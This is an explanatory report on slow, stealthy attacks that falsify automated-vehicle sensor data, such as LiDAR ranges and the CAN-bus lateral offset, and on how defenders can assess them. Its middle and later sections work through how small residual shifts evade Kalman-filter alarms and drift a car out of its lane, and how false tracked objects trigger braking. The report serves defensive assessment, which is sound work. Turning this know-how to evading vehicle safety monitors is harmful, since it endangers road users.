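# Slow attacks on vehicle sensing by an attacker who sees only part of the data: how to assess them and defend against them

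## How a vehicle turns sensor data into driving, and where a slow attack acts

An automated vehicle steers and brakes using measurements such as distances from laser pulses, camera images, satellite positions and its own turning rate. Anyone who can falsify one of these measurements can influence the driving without touching the steering or the brakes. A large, sudden error looks much like a broken sensor, so the vehicle's checks for broken sensors can catch it. A slow attack gets past these checks by spreading the error over many seconds or many drives, so that at any moment the false value differs from the true one by about as much as ordinary noise could cause.

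Two terms need fixing at the start. A partial-information attacker can observe only some of a vehicle's data, such as one sensor's output or some of the signals on the internal network. A longitudinal attack unfolds over time, across many sensor frames. (Vehicle engineers normally use "longitudinal" for the direction of travel. It does not have that sense here.)

The pairing of "partial-information" and "longitudinal" comes from a paper by researchers at Duke University and the University of Michigan. They first posted it on 6 March 2023 as *Securing Autonomous Vehicles Under Partial-Information Cyber Attacks on LiDAR Data*. LiDAR is a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A later version, *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), sets out general principles for attacks on any sensor before turning to LiDAR.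 By March 2025 the title was *What Would Trojans Do?* and Michael Reiter of Duke had joined as an author.

Control theorists had studied the same problem earlier, in abstract form. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira and colleagues (2012) modeled the attack at each instant as a function of the attacker's prior knowledge and the data they can read, and described attackers by their model knowledge, disclosure resources and disruption resources. Mo and Sinopoli worked out when false sensor data can make the error in the system's estimate grow without limit without triggering an alarm. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) point out that this line of work on hidden errors was mostly tested on abstract numerical examples and assumed an attacker who knew the full design.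 The Duke and Michigan paper added a real sensor's data format, working driving software, and an attacker who starts out knowing very little.

### From a LiDAR frame to the brakes

Most publicly documented driving software is a chain of modules. *Architecture 1.0*, the design of the open-source system Autoware, has seven parts: sensing, map, localization, perception, planning, control, and a vehicle interface. It is still the default in the current release, Autoware 2.0.0.

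The LiDAR first fires pulses at horizontal and vertical angles set by its geometry and times the echoes. It sends the results as datagrams, compact packets that contain a timestamp and, for each angle, a range or a null value if no echo came back. Because the angles are fixed, nearly all the information about the scene is in the ranges. Software combines the angles and ranges into a cloud of 3D points. One full sweep makes a frame, and LiDARs commonly produce ten frames a second.

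A detector, usually a neural network, then draws a 3D box around each group of points that resembles a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. It works on one frame at a time and often misses real objects or reports ones that do not exist. The tracker keeps a record, called a track, of each object. In each new frame, it predicts where every tracked object should be, matches the new boxes to those predictions, and updates the tracks. In the driving software used in the 2025 version of the Duke and Michigan paper, a track holds ten numbers: three for position, three for velocity and four for the bounding box. A false track is a track for an object that does not exist, and a missed track is a real object that the tracker has no record of.

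Prediction extends each track a few seconds into the future. Planning chooses a path and speed that keep clear of the predicted positions, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. If a track shows a car ahead and closing fast, the car's predicted path meets the vehicle's own and the planner brakes, whether or not the car exists.

Cameras and radar feed the same chain as LiDAR but supply different data. Hallyburton and Pajic, in *Securing Autonomous Vehicles Under Partial-Information Attacks*, list a 3D point cloud from LiDAR, a dense flat image from the camera, and sparse positions with Doppler speeds from radar. A flat image shows an object's direction well but not its distance, since a small car nearby and a large one farther away can fill the same pixels. The tracker therefore gets its distances mostly from LiDAR, which partly explains why this literature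 concentrates on LiDAR ranges.

Braking can also start without going through the tracker. Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* describes a module that treats the point cloud itself as the obstacles and checks it against the vehicle's predicted path. Its designers assume low speeds, about 15 km/h. An assessment of a vehicle's exposure has to cover both routes.

Learned software has so far changed this process less than one might expect. According to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, users can already replace the hand-written planner with a neural network, but that network takes in the same position estimate and tracked objects, so a false track would reach it in the same way. A single network that goes straight from camera images to a trajectory differs because it keeps no explicit list of objects for an alarm to monitor. Autoware's code includes one such network,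 but the default launch files leave it switched off. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, excludes such single-network designs, so the evidence about slow attacks mostly concerns modular software.

### From a position reading to the steering

The vehicle must also estimate its own position, heading and speed. In the default set-up that Autoware's *Localization* describes, one module matches the LiDAR point cloud to a stored map and another combines inertial sensor data with the vehicle's measured speed. A Kalman filter fuses the two results into a state estimate, which goes to planning, control and perception. The next map match also uses this estimate as its first guess, so an error in the estimate shifts where the match starts.

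A lane-keeping function works the same way with fewer parts. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulates one on a very light electric vehicle (380 kg) travelling at 20 km/h. A sensor measures the lateral offset, the distance from the centre of the lane. A single message carries the offset, heading and turning rate over the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), the internal network that links a vehicle's computers. A Kalman filter uses each message to update its estimate of the vehicle's state, and the controller computes the steering command from that estimate rather than from the raw reading. The cycle repeats every millisecond.

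A Kalman filter works by predicting, comparing and correcting. It predicts the present state from the previous estimate and the last steering command. It compares the sensor's reading with the reading that the prediction implies. Then it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading:

> estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − predicted reading)

The gain *K* sets how far the filter moves its prediction toward the measurement. When the filter estimates a single quantity, *K* lies between 0 and 1. It is closer to 1 if the sensor is precise and the prediction is poor, and closer to 0 in the opposite case. With several quantities, *K* becomes a matrix, and an unexpected measurement in one signal can then correct the estimate of another. The term in brackets is the residual, or innovation.

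As an example with invented numbers, suppose the filter predicts that the vehicle is 0.10 m left of the lane centre and the sensor reports 0.16 m. The residual is 0.06 m. With *K* = 0.2, the new estimate is 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.112 m.

Whether a residual of 0.06 m is suspicious depends on how large residuals normally are. Suppose that in ordinary driving they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. Then 99% of them are within about 0.13 m of zero, and an engineer might set an alarm to go off beyond that threshold. Such an alarm is called a residual monitor. The 0.06 m residual would not set it off, but 1% of ordinary readings would, and this share is its false-alarm rate. To check several signals at once, the usual monitor squares the residuals, scales them by their normal spread and compares the total with a single threshold. Engineers call this a chi-squared test.

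Ud din and Ahmed use a false-alarm rate of 1%. At a thousand readings a second, that means about ten false alarms every second. A vehicle couldn't brake for each one, so it needs another rule for how many alarms, over how long, call for a response. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker make larger changes to the data without being detected.

Real residuals also tend not to follow a bell curve. Sensor noise often has heavy tails, meaning that large errors occur more often than a bell curve predicts, so ud din and colleagues record attack-free driving and set their threshold at the level that a chosen share of samples exceeds. *Fault Detection Algorithm for Gaussian Mixture Noises*, on combined LiDAR and inertial positioning, instead transforms the residual until it roughly follows a bell curve and then applies the chi-squared test. Its aim is to catch ordinary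 sensor faults. Residual tests are well suited to these because a failing sensor, unlike an attacker, can't choose its error to stay under the threshold.

An attack is therefore usually called "stealthy" against a specific monitor if it keeps that monitor's alarm rate close to the normal false-alarm rate. Another monitor checking the same data may well detect it.

Many filters also keep wildly wrong readings out of the estimate. According to ROS Index's *autoware_ekf_localizer package from autoware_core repo*, the filter that Autoware uses measures how far each reading lies from the prediction, relative to the expected spread, and ignores readings beyond a set limit. It still accepts slightly wrong readings, and has to, because readings are always slightly off, even without an attack.

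### Why time matters

With the same invented numbers, the vehicle is exactly at the lane centre when its sensor starts to read a constant 0.05 m too far left. Without noise or steering, the first residual is 0.05 m, and with *K* = 0.2 the estimate moves to 0.01 m. That becomes the next prediction, so the next residual is 0.04 m, and the one after that is 0.032 m. After ten readings the residual has shrunk to about 0.005 m and the estimate has absorbed nearly nine tenths of the error. With noise included, the monitor from the earlier example would raise an alarm on the first false reading with a probability of about 6%, compared with its usual 1%. By the eleventh reading the probability is back to almost exactly 1%, although the sensor still reads 0.05 m too far left.

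If the estimate wrongly places the vehicle 0.05 m left of centre, the controller steers right until the estimate returns to zero. The vehicle is then really 0.05 m right of centre, while every reading looks normal. ud din and Ahmed describe the same mechanism in their lane-keeping loop, where a gradually growing bias enters the estimate without showing in the residual, and the controller's own action displaces the vehicle. The offset is particularly vulnerable because it accumulates from heading and speed over time, and the other two signals in the message, heading and turning rate, cannot be used to determine the vehicle's position in the lane.

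Absorbing small persistent errors is part of a filter's job, so a better filter would do this too. Autoware's filter continuously estimates a constant heading error and allows for it, because a sensor mounted at a slightly wrong angle produces that kind of error. In the data alone, a constant false offset can look the same as a misaligned sensor.

Trackers depend on time in a different way, because they commonly hold back a new track until enough evidence has built up. If a tracker reported every box from the detector, the vehicle would brake for objects that aren't there. Hallyburton and colleagues describe the standard method, which keeps a running score equal to the logarithm of the odds that the object is real. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 3 means a probability of about 95%. A detection close to the predicted position raises the score. A frame without such a detection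 lowers it, and the drop is larger if the sensor rarely misses real objects. If the sensor detects 90% of them, each miss lowers the score by 2.3. The tracker passes the object on to prediction and planning once the score crosses a threshold.

This works well against random mistakes, which rarely recur in the right place, but poorly against an attacker who makes a false object appear frame after frame and move as a car would, since each well-placed detection adds to the score. An attacker therefore has good reason to start with an object that seems harmless, let the tracker confirm it, and only then make it dangerous. The early phase matters to a defender because the data already contains evidence of the attack before the vehicle has any reason to react.

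Zhang and colleagues reach a similar view in their survey of research on laser spoofing. They describe two ways a fake vehicle could cause hard braking. It could appear directly in front, but current equipment cannot easily fake objects closer than about 5 m to a modern LiDAR. It could also appear at medium range and move, so that the tracker follows it and the prediction module extends its path into conflict with the real vehicle's path. They judge the second route more feasible. Tracking can also bridge frames in which the spoofing fails. The reasoning follows from how trackers work, but it consists of expert judgments drawn as diagrams by hand. The survey also shares several authors with the Duke and Michigan paper, so it is weak as independent confirmation.

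Finally, an attacker who is already in place and has no deadline can largely make up for poor information at any one instant by watching and waiting. In the 2025 version of the Duke and Michigan paper, the attacker runs a lightweight object detector on the compromised LiDAR data. The detector has a true-positive rate of only 57% and produces many false detections. But by following objects over several frames and acting only when conditions are favourable, the attacker picks a real object 90 to 95% of the time.

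### Inside the vehicle and outside it

Most research on sensor attacks concerns an attacker outside the vehicle, who shines a laser into a LiDAR, sends false radio signals to a satellite receiver, or places a printed pattern or an odd-shaped object where a sensor will pick it up. These attacks need no access to the vehicle's electronics, but they are demanding in other ways. The laser studies that Hallyburton and colleagues review inserted 60 to 200 false points and assumed precise aim at the sensor. The designers of the patterns and objects in that review had full access to the vehicle's neural networks. Zhang and colleagues add that a laser covers only a narrow angle and that newer LiDARs have countermeasures.

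An attacker with malicious code in a sensor's firmware or driver does not need to aim at the sensor and can alter any range in any frame, but has limited knowledge. Hallyburton and colleagues assume the attacker knows the packet format, the sensor's resolution and field of view, and roughly how it sits on the vehicle, but has no data from other sensors, no description of the surroundings and no view of what the driving software does with the frames. The packet format also prevents the attacker from freely changing the angles, and simple checks will catch too many points, too few points or irregular timestamps. Within those limits, the false data are well formed. They can also continue from one drive to the next, whereas a roadside laser loses its target when the vehicle drives on.

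For LiDAR, the threat of an inside attacker is plausible but largely a forecast. Hallyburton and colleagues cite firmware attacks that affected entertainment systems or drained batteries, but none that affected safety-critical parts. They call success against those parts "only a matter of time" because vehicles stay in service for over a decade and sensor firmware and drivers are openly published.

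The two groups disagree about how realistic attacks on the internal network are. ud din and Ahmed assume that whoever reaches the CAN bus can read every message and overwrite chosen ones, and they point to car thefts in which criminals used CAN-injection devices. Hallyburton and colleagues hold that modern vehicles block access to critical subsystems from the widely accessible diagnostic port, which makes attacks on control messages by that route unlikely. Both can be right, since vehicles and points of entry differ. The thefts prove that criminals do reach the network, but the lane-keeping attack requires a position between the lateral-offset sensor and the steering computer, which a thief with an injection device does not necessarily have.

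## Describing what the attacker can see, know and change

A car thief and an attacker who targets lane keeping can both have "access to the CAN bus", so that description is too vague to show whether a vehicle is exposed. An assessor therefore starts by writing down what each relevant attacker knows, can read and can change.

### Three resources

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* describes an attacker in terms of model knowledge, disclosure resources and disruption resources. Model knowledge is what the attacker knows, before the attack begins, about how the physical system responds to commands and how the controller and alarm work. Disclosure resources are the sensor readings and commands the attacker can read. Disruption resources are the readings and commands the attacker can falsify or block, along with any direct physical interference. Reading data does no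 harm by itself, but the attacker can use the data in a later attack.

Teixeira and colleagues treat what the attacker can see, know and change as three separate axes because attacks depend on them in very different proportions. An attacker who blocks messages needs only disruption resources. The receiver notices the missing data at once but may mistake it for a bad connection. A replay attack sends earlier genuine data in place of current data, so the attacker must be able to read and alter the same channels but needs no knowledge of the design. In a zero-dynamics attack, the attacker sends false commands whose effects cancel out in every output the system monitors. This requires an exact model of the physical system but, in principle, no live data. A covert attack falsifies commands and also removes their effects from the sensor readings, which requires full knowledge of the design. The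 slow attacks on vehicles most closely resemble bias injection, in which the attacker gradually introduces a constant error. This requires only limited model knowledge and no view of the system's state.

Replay is harder for an attacker with partial information. If they can replace only some channels, the live data on the others may contradict the replayed data. Avoiding that contradiction can require knowledge of the system model, which replay otherwise doesn't need.

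Eslami, Yu and Pirani (2026), in *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics*, applied the same three resources to a simplified model of how a car turns. Their results show that more knowledge does not always make an attacker more dangerous. If the monitored output is the turning rate alone, a zero-dynamics attack dies away by itself. If the vehicle measures both turning rate and sideways acceleration, no such attack exists, however well the attacker knows the car. They also note that an attacker may in practice have to read live data to set up the attack, whereas Teixeira and colleagues assumed that no live data was needed.

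### Four attackers side by side

The table describes what each of four attackers can see, know and change. The entries are typical research assumptions, and an assessor should replace them with facts about the actual vehicle.

| Attacker | Model knowledge at the start | Can read | Can change | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has full design knowledge | Vehicle dynamics, filter settings and alarm thresholds, or the weights of a neural network | Varies, often everything | Varies, from one sensor to all sensors and commands | Getting confidential design data |
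| Can only query the system | None | The output for each input they submit | The inputs | Making many attempts unnoticed |
| Is inside a single LiDAR | Packet format and datasheet | That sensor's own data | Mainly ranges, within a fixed packet format | Acting without seeing the other sensors or the result |
| Reads the internal network | None | All messages on that network | One signal in one message | Getting between the sensor and the computer that uses it |

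Researchers usually call the first two attackers "white-box" and "black-box". These labels describe only what the attacker knows about the model, not what the attacker can see or change. A black-box attacker who can submit thousands of inputs and watch each result can still see a great deal. It is hard to see how anyone could make that many attempts on a moving vehicle, so a realistic attacker of this kind probably works on a copy of the software.

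An attacker can also use knowledge of the system while preparing an attack. ud din and Ahmed give the example of an attack generator by Khazraei and colleagues. Its designers trained it with access to the filter's model and internal values, although it needs less information once it is in use. An entry of "none" under model knowledge must therefore mean that the attacker had no such knowledge during preparation either.

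Ud din and Ahmed give their own network attacker access that depends on the CAN bus not authenticating messages. They also assume that the attacker can record long stretches of normal driving without anyone noticing, and that driving conditions during the attack resemble those in the recording. The last assumption deserves the most scrutiny, but they tested it only mildly, by running the attack in the same simulated vehicle during a manoeuvre the attacker had not recorded.

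### The attacker inside one sensor

Hallyburton and colleagues describe the sensor-level attacker in the most detail. This attacker knows four facts in advance:

1. the size and layout of the sensor's data packets, which they cannot alter;
2. the packets' timestamps, which they can alter;
3. datasheet values such as resolution and field of view;
4. that the sensor sits level, with two of its axes parallel to the ground.

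The first three follow from the make and model. The fourth is an assumption about how the vehicle maker mounts the sensor, and it would be false for a LiDAR tilted towards the kerb.

The attacker has to infer everything else. They can work out the frame rate from the timestamps and the sensor's height from the points where its lowest beams meet the road. They can also estimate which way the sensor faces. Hallyburton and colleagues tested the height estimate on KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of recorded driving data, and found that the errors were small on average and did not weaken the attacks.

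An attacker can add a false object, or replay old frames in their original or reverse order, without knowing where real objects are. The attacker does need to know this to remove a real car from the data or to carry out a line-of-sight shift, which moves an object's LiDAR points nearer or farther along the same direction so that they still match the flat camera image. For these two attacks, the malicious code needs its own object detector, which must keep up with the sensor. Hallyburton and colleagues concede that this may be difficult without parallel computing hardware, though they cite compression methods that cut the computation sixteenfold with little loss. The description of the attacker should therefore include the spare computing power in or near the sensor.

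The attacker cannot see the other sensors or the driving software, however long they watch the LiDAR data. They never learn for certain which other sensors the vehicle has, and they cannot directly check whether it has taken a false object as real. They may notice the vehicle braking, because the whole scene shifts in the LiDAR data, but by then the attack has already had its effect.

### Four checks at the receiver

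Hallyburton and colleagues define four pass-or-fail tests that need little computation and that the computer receiving the LiDAR packets can run. The data must pass all four.

The first test checks whether a sweep contains more points than the sensor can produce. A LiDAR normally returns at most one point per direction, or two in dual-return mode, which records two echoes per pulse. For example, a hypothetical sensor with 32 vertical and 2,000 horizontal angles can produce at most 64,000 points per sweep in single-return mode, so a sweep with more must contain false points. The test misses an attacker who only moves existing points or fills in directions that had no echo, because the total stays within the limit.

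A second test sets a minimum number of points. Most pulses come back, though some do not, such as those sent into open sky, so a collapse in the count suggests that someone has blinded the sensor or deleted data. The minimum must be low enough for an open, empty road, so the test can catch only large losses. With the invented sensor, and vertical angles about 1.3° apart, the back of a car 20 m ahead accounts for roughly 90 points, or 0.14% of the maximum. Deleting them would leave the count far above a workable minimum.

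The third test is a residual monitor that the receiver runs on the interval between packets. A spinning LiDAR's direction depends on the time, so the test also protects the horizontal angles. It detects dropped, added or noticeably delayed packets, but a replay passes if the old packets carry fresh and regular timestamps. The threshold needs care because packets arrive so often. One Velodyne model sends about 175 packets per sweep, so at ten sweeps a second a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 17 or 18 false alarms every second.

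The last test applies only in dual-return mode, where the second echo must be farther away than the first. It rules out a false second echo in front of the true first one, so an attacker who adds an object as a second echo has to put it behind something real. But automated vehicles rarely use dual-return mode, and in single-return mode the data always pass the test. A receiver that expects single returns would do better to raise an alarm when the data switch to dual-return mode unannounced.

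All four tests check the form of the data, not its content. An attacker who changes only ranges, keeps the number of points plausible and leaves the timing alone will pass them, and Hallyburton and colleagues designed their attacks to do that. The tests still exclude crude attacks with almost no overhead. A receiver could run all of them, but an assessor has to find out which ones a particular vehicle does run.

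### Routes into the vehicle

Hallyburton and colleagues describe three routes to a sensor besides physical access. A supplier, or someone who infiltrates one, could build malicious code or circuitry into the sensor before delivery. A compromised software update could add malicious code later. An outsider could also get in through a wireless interface such as Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or the cellular network.

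The attacker's route in affects what they can see, know and change. An attacker who tampers with sensors at the factory has to plan the attack in advance, perhaps without knowing which vehicle each sensor will end up in, while one who controls the updates can correct mistakes and reach many vehicles at once. Code inside the sensor can also alter data before the usual cryptographic protection is applied, so the false data would pass message authentication.

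Hallyburton and colleagues cite reports from large suppliers as evidence that sensors have weaknesses of this kind. A sensor weakness does not by itself amount to an attack on a vehicle, and most publicly recorded incidents involve other kinds of attack.

### What people have demonstrated

The best-documented case is still the 2015 Jeep attack. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) showed that they could remotely control some physical functions of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee by entering through its touch-screen entertainment system. In a test drive described in Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls*, they cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

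Fiat Chrysler recalled 1,416,903 vehicles. According to its filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461*, 2017), the attack had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to an affected vehicle and a long time to write the code. The manufacturer had an interest in making the attack sound difficult. The statement is also less reassuring than it looks because attackers can learn on one vehicle and then attack another. The mobile network operator closed the long-range route on 22 July 2015, and Fiat Chrysler's software update removed the short-range route from the vehicles that received it.

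The regulator opened its own inquiry two days later. Its file, NHTSA's *Investigation* (2015), listed no complaints, crashes or injuries, and the only event on record was the researchers' demonstration. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns* reports that Fiat Chrysler had said publicly that nobody had ever unlawfully hacked one of its vehicles remotely, but the manufacturer's column in the file was still blank.

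The US National Vulnerability Database also records car theft by CAN injection. Its entry *CVE-2023-29389* concerns the 2021 Toyota RAV4, whose computers automatically trusted messages from one another. Thieves sent forged messages reporting that a valid key was present, and the entry dates one such case to July 2022. The method was still being reported in 2026, when La Opinión's *Atención* described it as documented in several countries and taking less than two minutes. However, the forged messages concerned the key, and the thieves did not need to watch the CAN traffic for weeks or keep up the deception while the car was moving.

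Warnings about remote access continued in July 2026. *Experts warn 2.2 million cars could be at risk of hijacking* (Cawley, 2026) reported a weakness involving Bluetooth. *Aftermarket Anti-Theft Device Owners Don't Know How Vulnerable They Are To Hacking* (Hughes, 2026) described a security system that used-car dealers often install, which can lie dormant in a car until hackers activate it to get in. Such equipment does not appear in the manufacturer's design documents, so an assessor who works only from those documents will miss it. A 2026 outage at Intoxalock, reported by ud din and colleagues, affected about 150,000 vehicles fitted with the company's ignition interlocks. Many vehicles can therefore depend on one outside company, although this outage interrupted a service and did not falsify measurements.

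### What people suspect

The most prominent suspicion concerns LiDARs made in China. In December 2024 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, argued that the sensors' processors could hide malicious code or firmware backdoors that are hard to detect, and that Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with the state. CarSifu's *Chinese lidar sensors pose hacking risk to US defence equipment, says report* covers this argument, which is about what could happen, not code that anyone has found. *Mapping a Trade Tool Kit for National and Economic Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that links between private companies and the Chinese government can be unclear and that unsubstantiated conjecture can raise tensions without improving security.

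In August 2026 TechCrunch reported that Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, was testing Chinese LiDARs for security weaknesses (summarised in Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks*, 2026). The report relies on two unnamed sources, who said that one or more companies in the electric and autonomous vehicle industry were paying for the work. The laboratory told TechCrunch that it could not discuss the project. The interest is commercial, because Chinese manufacturers have largely driven the price of LiDARs down from tens of thousands of dollars to a few hundred, and US carmakers would like to use the Chinese sensors. At least two bills before Congress would ban them.

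Officials and lawmakers worry mainly that the sensors could send data to China or let someone disable many vehicles at once, neither of which is a slow attack. But a hidden backdoor would give whoever controls it much the same access as the sensor-level attacker has, so the laboratory's findings would be relevant here if it published them. Finding a backdoor would demonstrate a route to that access that has so far only been forecast. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because malicious code can stay dormant until a particular condition triggers it, and ordinary testing may never produce that condition.

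None of these incidents involved anyone altering a vehicle's safety-critical sensor data over time. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, malware that reportedly infected an industrial control system. Teixeira and colleagues describe it as able to record and manipulate the system's data, and they count replay among its modes of operation. The absence of a vehicle case is some evidence that such attacks are rare or not yet worth the effort. That evidence would be stronger if the attacks were easy to recognize, but a crash after a successful slow attack might look like a sensor fault or a driving error.

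### Attackers who know everything, and attackers who never learn

With so little history to go on, an assessor may assume the worst and describe an attacker who knows the whole design. This is a sound upper limit, because a vehicle that stays safe against that attacker does not depend on keeping its design secret. But confidential design data is hard to get. If the assessor treats the upper limit as the likely case, the attack will be rated as difficult in a formal risk score and may drop off the list of things to fix.

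ud din and Ahmed tested how much that knowledge is worth. They ran nearly the same simulated attack twice, once with the vehicle's model, the filter settings and the alarm statistics, and once with only recorded traffic. The effects on the vehicle and on the alarms were comparable. In that system at least, an assessor who rated the attack by the difficulty of obtaining the design would have rated it far too low.

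An attacker who starts with "no model knowledge" can gain it over time. From recordings alone, ud din and Ahmed's attacker estimated the normal size of the filter's residual to within about 1%. Valasek and Miller's work on the Jeep also took a long time, according to the manufacturer, and they had to find out most of what they needed for themselves. A description of the attacker should therefore state how long they can watch and what would make their knowledge out of date, such as a software update or a change of tyres.

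Each attacker entry should also name a physical goal because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, success against one component does not prove harm to the vehicle. For the lane-keeping function, an entry might describe an attacker who starts without design documents, has recorded all traffic on the steering network for a month, can replace only the lateral offset, and cannot see the alarm's threshold. This attacker wants the vehicle to leave its lane while the residual monitor's alarm rate stays near 1%. Engineers can check each part of the entry against the vehicle. If they find that an intruder could add a second offset message but not replace the genuine one, the attack is not possible as described, and the entry has to change.

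## Calculating how far a hidden error can push the vehicle

The filter's gain, the monitor's threshold and the vehicle's physics determine whether an attacker who can replace only the lateral offset can push the vehicle out of its lane unnoticed, and how long that takes. The defender knows all three, so they can calculate the worst case in advance.

### An error that looks like a real change

The calculation comes from work on electricity grids. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) studied how a control centre estimates the state of a grid from many meters at once. The software finds the state that best fits the readings, works out what each meter should show in that state, and raises an alarm if the total mismatch between the expected and actual readings is too large. It uses only the current readings.

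False data provably pass a check on the mismatch between received and expected readings if the genuine data would have passed and the falsification changes the readings as some real change of state would. The estimate then moves by exactly that change of state, and the expected readings move with it, so the mismatch stays the same.

Suppose two sensors measure a car's lateral offset as 0.10 m and 0.14 m, and the software averages them to get 0.12 m. Each reading is 0.02 m from the estimate. If an attacker adds 0.30 m to both readings, the estimate becomes 0.42 m, and each reading is still 0.02 m from it. If the attacker can change only the first reading, the readings become 0.40 m and 0.14 m, the estimate becomes 0.27 m, and each reading is now 0.13 m from it.

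Protection therefore comes from having more readings than unknown quantities. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls more meters than the number of surplus readings can always find a hidden error. Far fewer meters are often enough. In a test power grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who controlled ten could in most cases put a chosen error into one chosen quantity.

The grid attack required the grid's current layout, which changes with daily maintenance and is normally available only to the control centre. A car is an easier target in this respect because the relation between its position and its sensor readings hardly changes.

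### What changes when the filter remembers

A Kalman filter is harder to fool. If both offset sensors jump by 0.30 m between two readings, they still agree with each other but no longer match the filter's prediction. According to ud din and colleagues, perfect concealment requires the false displacement to develop over time just as a real one would. A false sideways speed would have to die away, because the tyres damp a real one, but a false lateral offset can stay constant, since a car driving parallel to the lane stays the same distance off centre.

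Noise relaxes this requirement. As *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) points out, an attacker can hide false data within the uncertainty that the system has to accept anyway. The defender's problem is then to work out where the estimate ends up if an attacker shifts every residual by a small amount. For a linear system with a steady filter gain, the answer is

> e(k+1) = A e(k) − A K d(k)

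*k* counts the readings, and *d* is the shift in the residual. The error *e* is the true state minus the filter's prediction, counting only the part the attack causes. *K* is the filter gain, and *A* describes how the state carries over from one reading to the next. When there are several quantities, *e* and *d* are lists of numbers, and *A* and *K* are matrices.

The formula follows from the filter's update and prediction steps. The filter adds *K* times the residual to its prediction, so a shift *d* moves the estimate by *K d* and changes the error from *e* to *e* − *K d*. The next prediction multiplies this error by *A*. The steering command cancels out because the filter includes it in its prediction.

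In normal driving, genuine readings also pull the estimate back towards the truth. The formula omits this correction because the attacker now decides how the residual shifts, so only the vehicle's own dynamics determine how earlier errors change over time.

### Bounded, steady or runaway growth

Suppose the residual's standard deviation is 0.10 m, *K* is 0.1 and the sensor delivers ten readings a second. An attacker shifts every residual by half a standard deviation, 0.05 m. Each reading then moves the estimate 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 m in the wrong direction.

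Those 5 mm change over time according to the error's mode, the pattern of motion it belongs to. Each mode has an eigenvalue of *A*, which multiplies the error from one reading to the next. The table varies only this eigenvalue and keeps the gain and the shift fixed.

| Mode | Multiplier per reading | Error after 18 s | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, fast | 0.90 | 0.045 m | 0.045 m |
| Stable, slow | 0.99 | 0.41 m | 0.50 m |
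| Integrating | 1 | 0.90 m | None |
| Unstable | 1.01 | 2.5 m | None |

On a stable mode, old errors fade, and the total levels off once the fading balances the new errors. Lateral position is an integrating mode, where old errors never fade, because it is the running total of sideways movement. Its error therefore grows by 0.05 m every second and after 18 seconds reaches 0.9 m, the half-lane width in ud din and Ahmed's lane-keeping test. A mode labelled stable can still matter, since the slow stable mode accumulates nearly half as much error as the integrating one in those 18 seconds.

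An unstable mode amplifies old errors. Ud din and colleagues argue that an attack on such a mode can be detected because the falsification has to grow as fast as the error. This is doubtful if the attacker controls every sensor in which the growth would show. The receiver gets only the sum of the true reading and the falsification, and that sum can look ordinary while both parts grow. A defender should treat unstable modes as the most exposed.

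The 0.05 m shift causes few extra alarms. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate goes off when the residual is more than about 0.26 m from zero. With the shift, it goes off on 2.0% of readings, which over 18 seconds means 3.6 alarms on average instead of 1.8. Counting alarms in a single drive couldn't reliably reveal that difference. A monitor that adds up residuals over time would detect the shift much sooner.

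A patient attacker can come even closer to the normal rate:

| Shift of the residual | Alarm rate | Drift | Time to 0.9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 1.2% | 0.025 m/s | 36 s |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.05 m/s | 18 s |
| 1 | 5.8% | 0.10 m/s | 9 s |
| 2 | 28% | 0.20 m/s | 4.5 s |

This drift keeps growing, whereas the constant sensor error of 0.05 m had no further effect once the filter had absorbed it. To keep the residual shifted, the attacker has to increase the falsification as the error grows, so after 18 seconds the sensor reports a position almost a metre from the true one. The reported values still look normal because the controller keeps the estimate centred. The filter's calculated uncertainty doesn't reveal the error either, because it depends on the assumed noise rather than the readings. With these numbers, it would stay at about 0.03 m.

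### When there is no upper limit

Control theorists call a system perfectly attackable if a stealthy attacker can make the estimation error as large as they like, given enough time. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) gave a necessary and sufficient condition for an attacker to destabilise a system in this way. Mo and Sinopoli have since acknowledged that one of their proofs was wrong, but the statement it was meant to prove is true, and they have published a sketch of a correct proof.

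Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the condition in a form that a defender can check. A linear system with a Kalman filter and bell-curve noise is perfectly attackable exactly when at least one mode meets all of these requirements:

1. errors in the mode do not die away by themselves;
2. the attacker can falsify every sensor in which the mode shows;
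3. the falsified readings can push the estimation error into the mode.

The paper calls the first requirement "unstable", but its definition includes a multiplier of exactly 1. A reader who takes the word in its everyday sense would wrongly conclude that an ordinary, well-behaved car is safe from the attack.

The lane-keeping function meets all three conditions. Lateral offset is an integrating quantity, and its mode shows in only one signal, which the attacker can replace. The filter uses that signal to correct the offset, so false values get into the estimate. Heading is better protected because a heading error soon shows in the offset as well, so the attacker would need to falsify both signals. An attacker who did so, however, could make the position error grow with the square of time.

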